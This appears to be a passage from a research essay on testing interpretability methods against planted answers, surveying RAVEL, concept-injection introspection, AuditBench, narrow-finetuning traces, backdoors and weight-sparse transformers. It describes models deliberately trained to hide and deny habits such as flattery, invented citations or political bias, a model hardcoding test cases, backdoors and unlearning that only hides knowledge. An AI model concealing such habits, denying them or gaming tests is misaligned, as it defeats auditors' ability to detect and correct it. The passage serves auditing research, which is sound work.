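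The answer key for such a model shows which attention heads and MLPs carry each variable, but not how the variable is arranged inside them. To pass, a single-dimension method should flag neurons or coordinates only in the right components, and swapping their values should change the output in the way expected from the key. If the method finds nothing, the variable may be spread over many axes of the right component.

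### Facts with several attributes

RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, uses facts that an ordinary language model can already recall as its answer key, rather than planting answers in the model. For example, Paris is in France and its people speak French, while Tokyo is in Japan and its people speak Japanese. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt about Paris and replaces the supposed "country" part of the activations with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The benchmark's score averages how often the targeted fact changes as intended and how often the other facts stay the same.

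A coordinate with no effect scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, while replacing the whole vector scores 1 and 0, so both average 0.5. A single coordinate's score is therefore meaningful only if it is well above 0.5. In the original tests on Llama 2 7B, the best method learned its directions from labelled examples of several attributes at once, and those directions mixed many coordinates.

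The facts are certain, but the answer key is based on the assumption that the model stores them separately. If the model derives the language from the country, replacing the country should change both. A method that found the model's real "country" variable would then lose points because the language also changed.

### Concepts added while the model runs

Researchers can also plant a concept for the length of one conversation, as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey computed a vector for a word by taking the activations on a prompt about it and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then added the vector to Claude's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model first reported noticing something and then named the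 right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

The order matters in that study because the vector makes the word more likely to appear, so a model could guess the answer from what it has just written. This isn't a problem for someone labelling a dimension, because they use the words that appear in the text as evidence. Their method would pass if a judge who sees only the samples could pick the planted word from, for example, 50 candidates far more often than the 2 percent expected by chance.

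The same setup could test single coordinates. The experimenter would keep only the k largest entries of a known concept vector, rescale the result to the original length, and lower k step by step from 4,096 to 1. At k = 1, only one coordinate is changed, and the experimenter has a known candidate for the concept it represents. If the judge's accuracy has already collapsed at k = 200, samples generated by changing one coordinate can't be expected to reveal the concept.

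Asking the model about a coordinate is less promising, because models could rarely locate injected random directions in the follow-up described earlier. The answer key is also only approximate, because a vector for "bread" also contains anything else that distinguishes that prompt from the others, perhaps food in general.

### Models trained to hide a habit

Finetuning, or further training of a finished model, can plant habits much closer to those an auditor might look for in practice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each habit with either 3,000 conversations that display it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit its habit, using either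 a milder or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and a judge model decided whether any of them described the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the habit |
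|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied openings from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with varied choices from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Tools that use activations helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

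The agent failed partly because it didn't always use the evidence it had. Sparse autoencoder features raised its success at finding one model's bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. For another model, which cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Honesty steering did harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

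To pass this test, single-neuron or single-coordinate edits would have to produce samples that help the agent find more habits than it finds by chatting alone. These samples would also have to help more than samples from edits along random directions with equal effect, since any strong edit might weaken the training against confessing. Running the same agent on the unmodified Llama model would show how often the agent's ten guesses include a habit that nobody planted.

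Other activation tools have done better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents using their models for describing activations outperformed baseline agents on a benchmark with an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. In an earlier game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had trained a model to conceal.

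### Traces left by narrow training

A method can find a planted habit because the planting was clumsy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after finetuning and computed

δ = average of (h after − h before)

for each of the first five tokens, at the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the finetuning, yet δ usually revealed its subject. Training on number sequences had given one model a preference for cats. When the researchers added a multiple of δ to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cozy cat coffee.

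The tests covered 33 finetuned models, most of which had learned false facts from invented documents. An agent that saw the tokens δ promotes and the steered texts, and could send five prompts, identified the broad aim of the finetuning for 91 percent of the models. The best agent without this information did so for 39 percent, although it could send 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on the details, with the first scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30 percent of the models and the second for 1 percent.

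Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a constant push toward baking improves the predictions on all of them. Removing the push made the models worse at predicting the finetuning texts, and two of three models then predicted ordinary web text better. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged a score above 2. Finetuning a model into a general chat assistant left few traces or none.

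Mixed training data may help reconcile the two sets of results. In AuditBench, the models trained on conversations saw 3,000 generic ones alongside the 3,000 that displayed the habit, the same one-to-one mixture on which the agents failed in Minder and colleagues' tests. This may be one reason activation tools helped on the models trained on documents but not on those trained on conversations. But Minder and colleagues tested mixing only with documents, and their agents could compare each model with the original, which is a large advantage in itself.

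The corresponding test for a single coordinate is to add only the largest entry of δ to the activations and check whether the samples still reveal the subject. They won't if δ is spread evenly over the coordinates.

### Finding planted behaviour from neurons

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap also compare a finetuned model with its base version, but neuron by neuron, to find the neurons behind the new behaviour. They apply this to three kinds of planted behaviour. A backdoor appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from training on a narrow kind of bad example. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it, as the cat model did.

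They report that neurons help an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and they built methods that find it from the weights. They also report that finetuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had. If so, a description of a neuron in the base model remains useful after finetuning, and an auditor can interpret the change as existing functions being strengthened, weakened or connected differently.

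This is the best support so far for using single units as an auditing tool, but it depends on having the base version. Someone studying what ordinary pretraining put into a model has no useful earlier copy to subtract, because the natural candidate, a network with random weights, differs from the trained one in every neuron.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. If so, the expected answer for those models, that the knowledge is gone, is wrong, and a researcher who used it to score a method for inspecting them would count a correct finding as a mistake.

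Planted backdoors also allow a stricter test, which is whether steering can switch the behaviour off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this on 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models. This worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering setting disabled the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

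### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can also train a network whose own circuits are easy to read, instead of planting an answer in it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

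The rotation argument does not apply to such a network, because rotating its stream would fill its matrices with nonzero weights, which the training rule forbids. The stored axes are therefore special by design. Each neuron can read or write only a few coordinates, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one, holding everything else at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One of its coordinates is positive after an opening double quote and negative after an opening single quote, and an attention head copies that value to the end of the string.

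Another coordinate, 1249, holds the nesting depth of a list. The network estimates this depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so two brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but 0.03 in 60. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would treat a long nested list as flat and close it with too few brackets, and the complete network did. A single-dimension method passes this test if its label for coordinate 1249 is enough to predict that failure. The label "nesting depth" is not enough, because the failure results from how the network computes the depth.

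They also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they pushed the sparse network's quote coordinate toward "single" and applied the translated push to the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example, about when to end a line of code with a colon, worked less well. The translated push can change many coordinates in the ordinary network at once, so its success doesn't show that any one of them represents the quote type.

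A 2026 replication confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits and that these look readable, but it also found that the search can return circuits the full network doesn't use. On a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a man's name and "when" a woman's, about 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.

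A second check used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full network gave the right pronoun 81 percent of the time, but many of the extracted circuits gave it almost no probability. Some units also had different roles after pruning. One distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned network, so a label based on the circuit would have misdescribed the unit's role in the full network.

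The objection applies to some parts of the original work more than others. The replication zeroed the removed nodes, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful than holding the nodes at their averages would have. The objection also doesn't affect the bracket prediction, since the complete network made the predicted mistake. Gao and colleagues call their own removal test an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way.

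### From planted answers to ordinary ones

Passing a planted test is stronger evidence that a method works when bad methods rarely pass. Suppose we think a method has a 30 percent chance of working on ordinary dimensions. A working method would pass the test 95 percent of the time, and a bad one would pass 60 percent of the time because the planted answer is easy to find. A pass then raises our estimate from 30 to 40 percent, while a failure lowers it to 5 percent. If a bad method would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the estimate to 80 percent.

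Many planted answers are probably easy to find. A Tracr variable has its own coordinates, while Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get an ordinary fact wrong. The habits in AuditBench are more diffuse, but the researchers planted them with a rank-64 adapter, which can change each weight matrix's output along at most 64 directions in a stream of 8,192 coordinates. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour that emerges more diffusely in training may be harder to audit. A planted habit also has a one-sentence description, because somebody wrote the sentence first, while a coordinate that ordinary training produced may have none.

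Some planted answers, however, are harder to find than the meaning of an ordinary coordinate, because the model has been trained to hide them. The AuditBench models, for example, were trained to deny their habits. The average success rate across tools fell from 51 percent on the easiest kind of model to 22 percent on the hardest, although the 14 habits were the same. A failure on the hardest kind is therefore weaker evidence against a method than the calculation above suggests.

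To test whether a method detects a planted answer or only the traces left by planting it, researchers can plant the same answer several times, making it less conspicuous each time. For a finetuned habit, they could mix in more unrelated text each time and check that the model still has the habit. They need this check because in one of the Llama models that Minder and colleagues tested, adding just one unrelated text for every ten finetuning texts removed the traces but also weakened the false facts the model was supposed to learn. If a method stops working once the traces fade, even though the habit is as strong as before, it was detecting the finetuning and would probably find nothing in a dimension from ordinary training.
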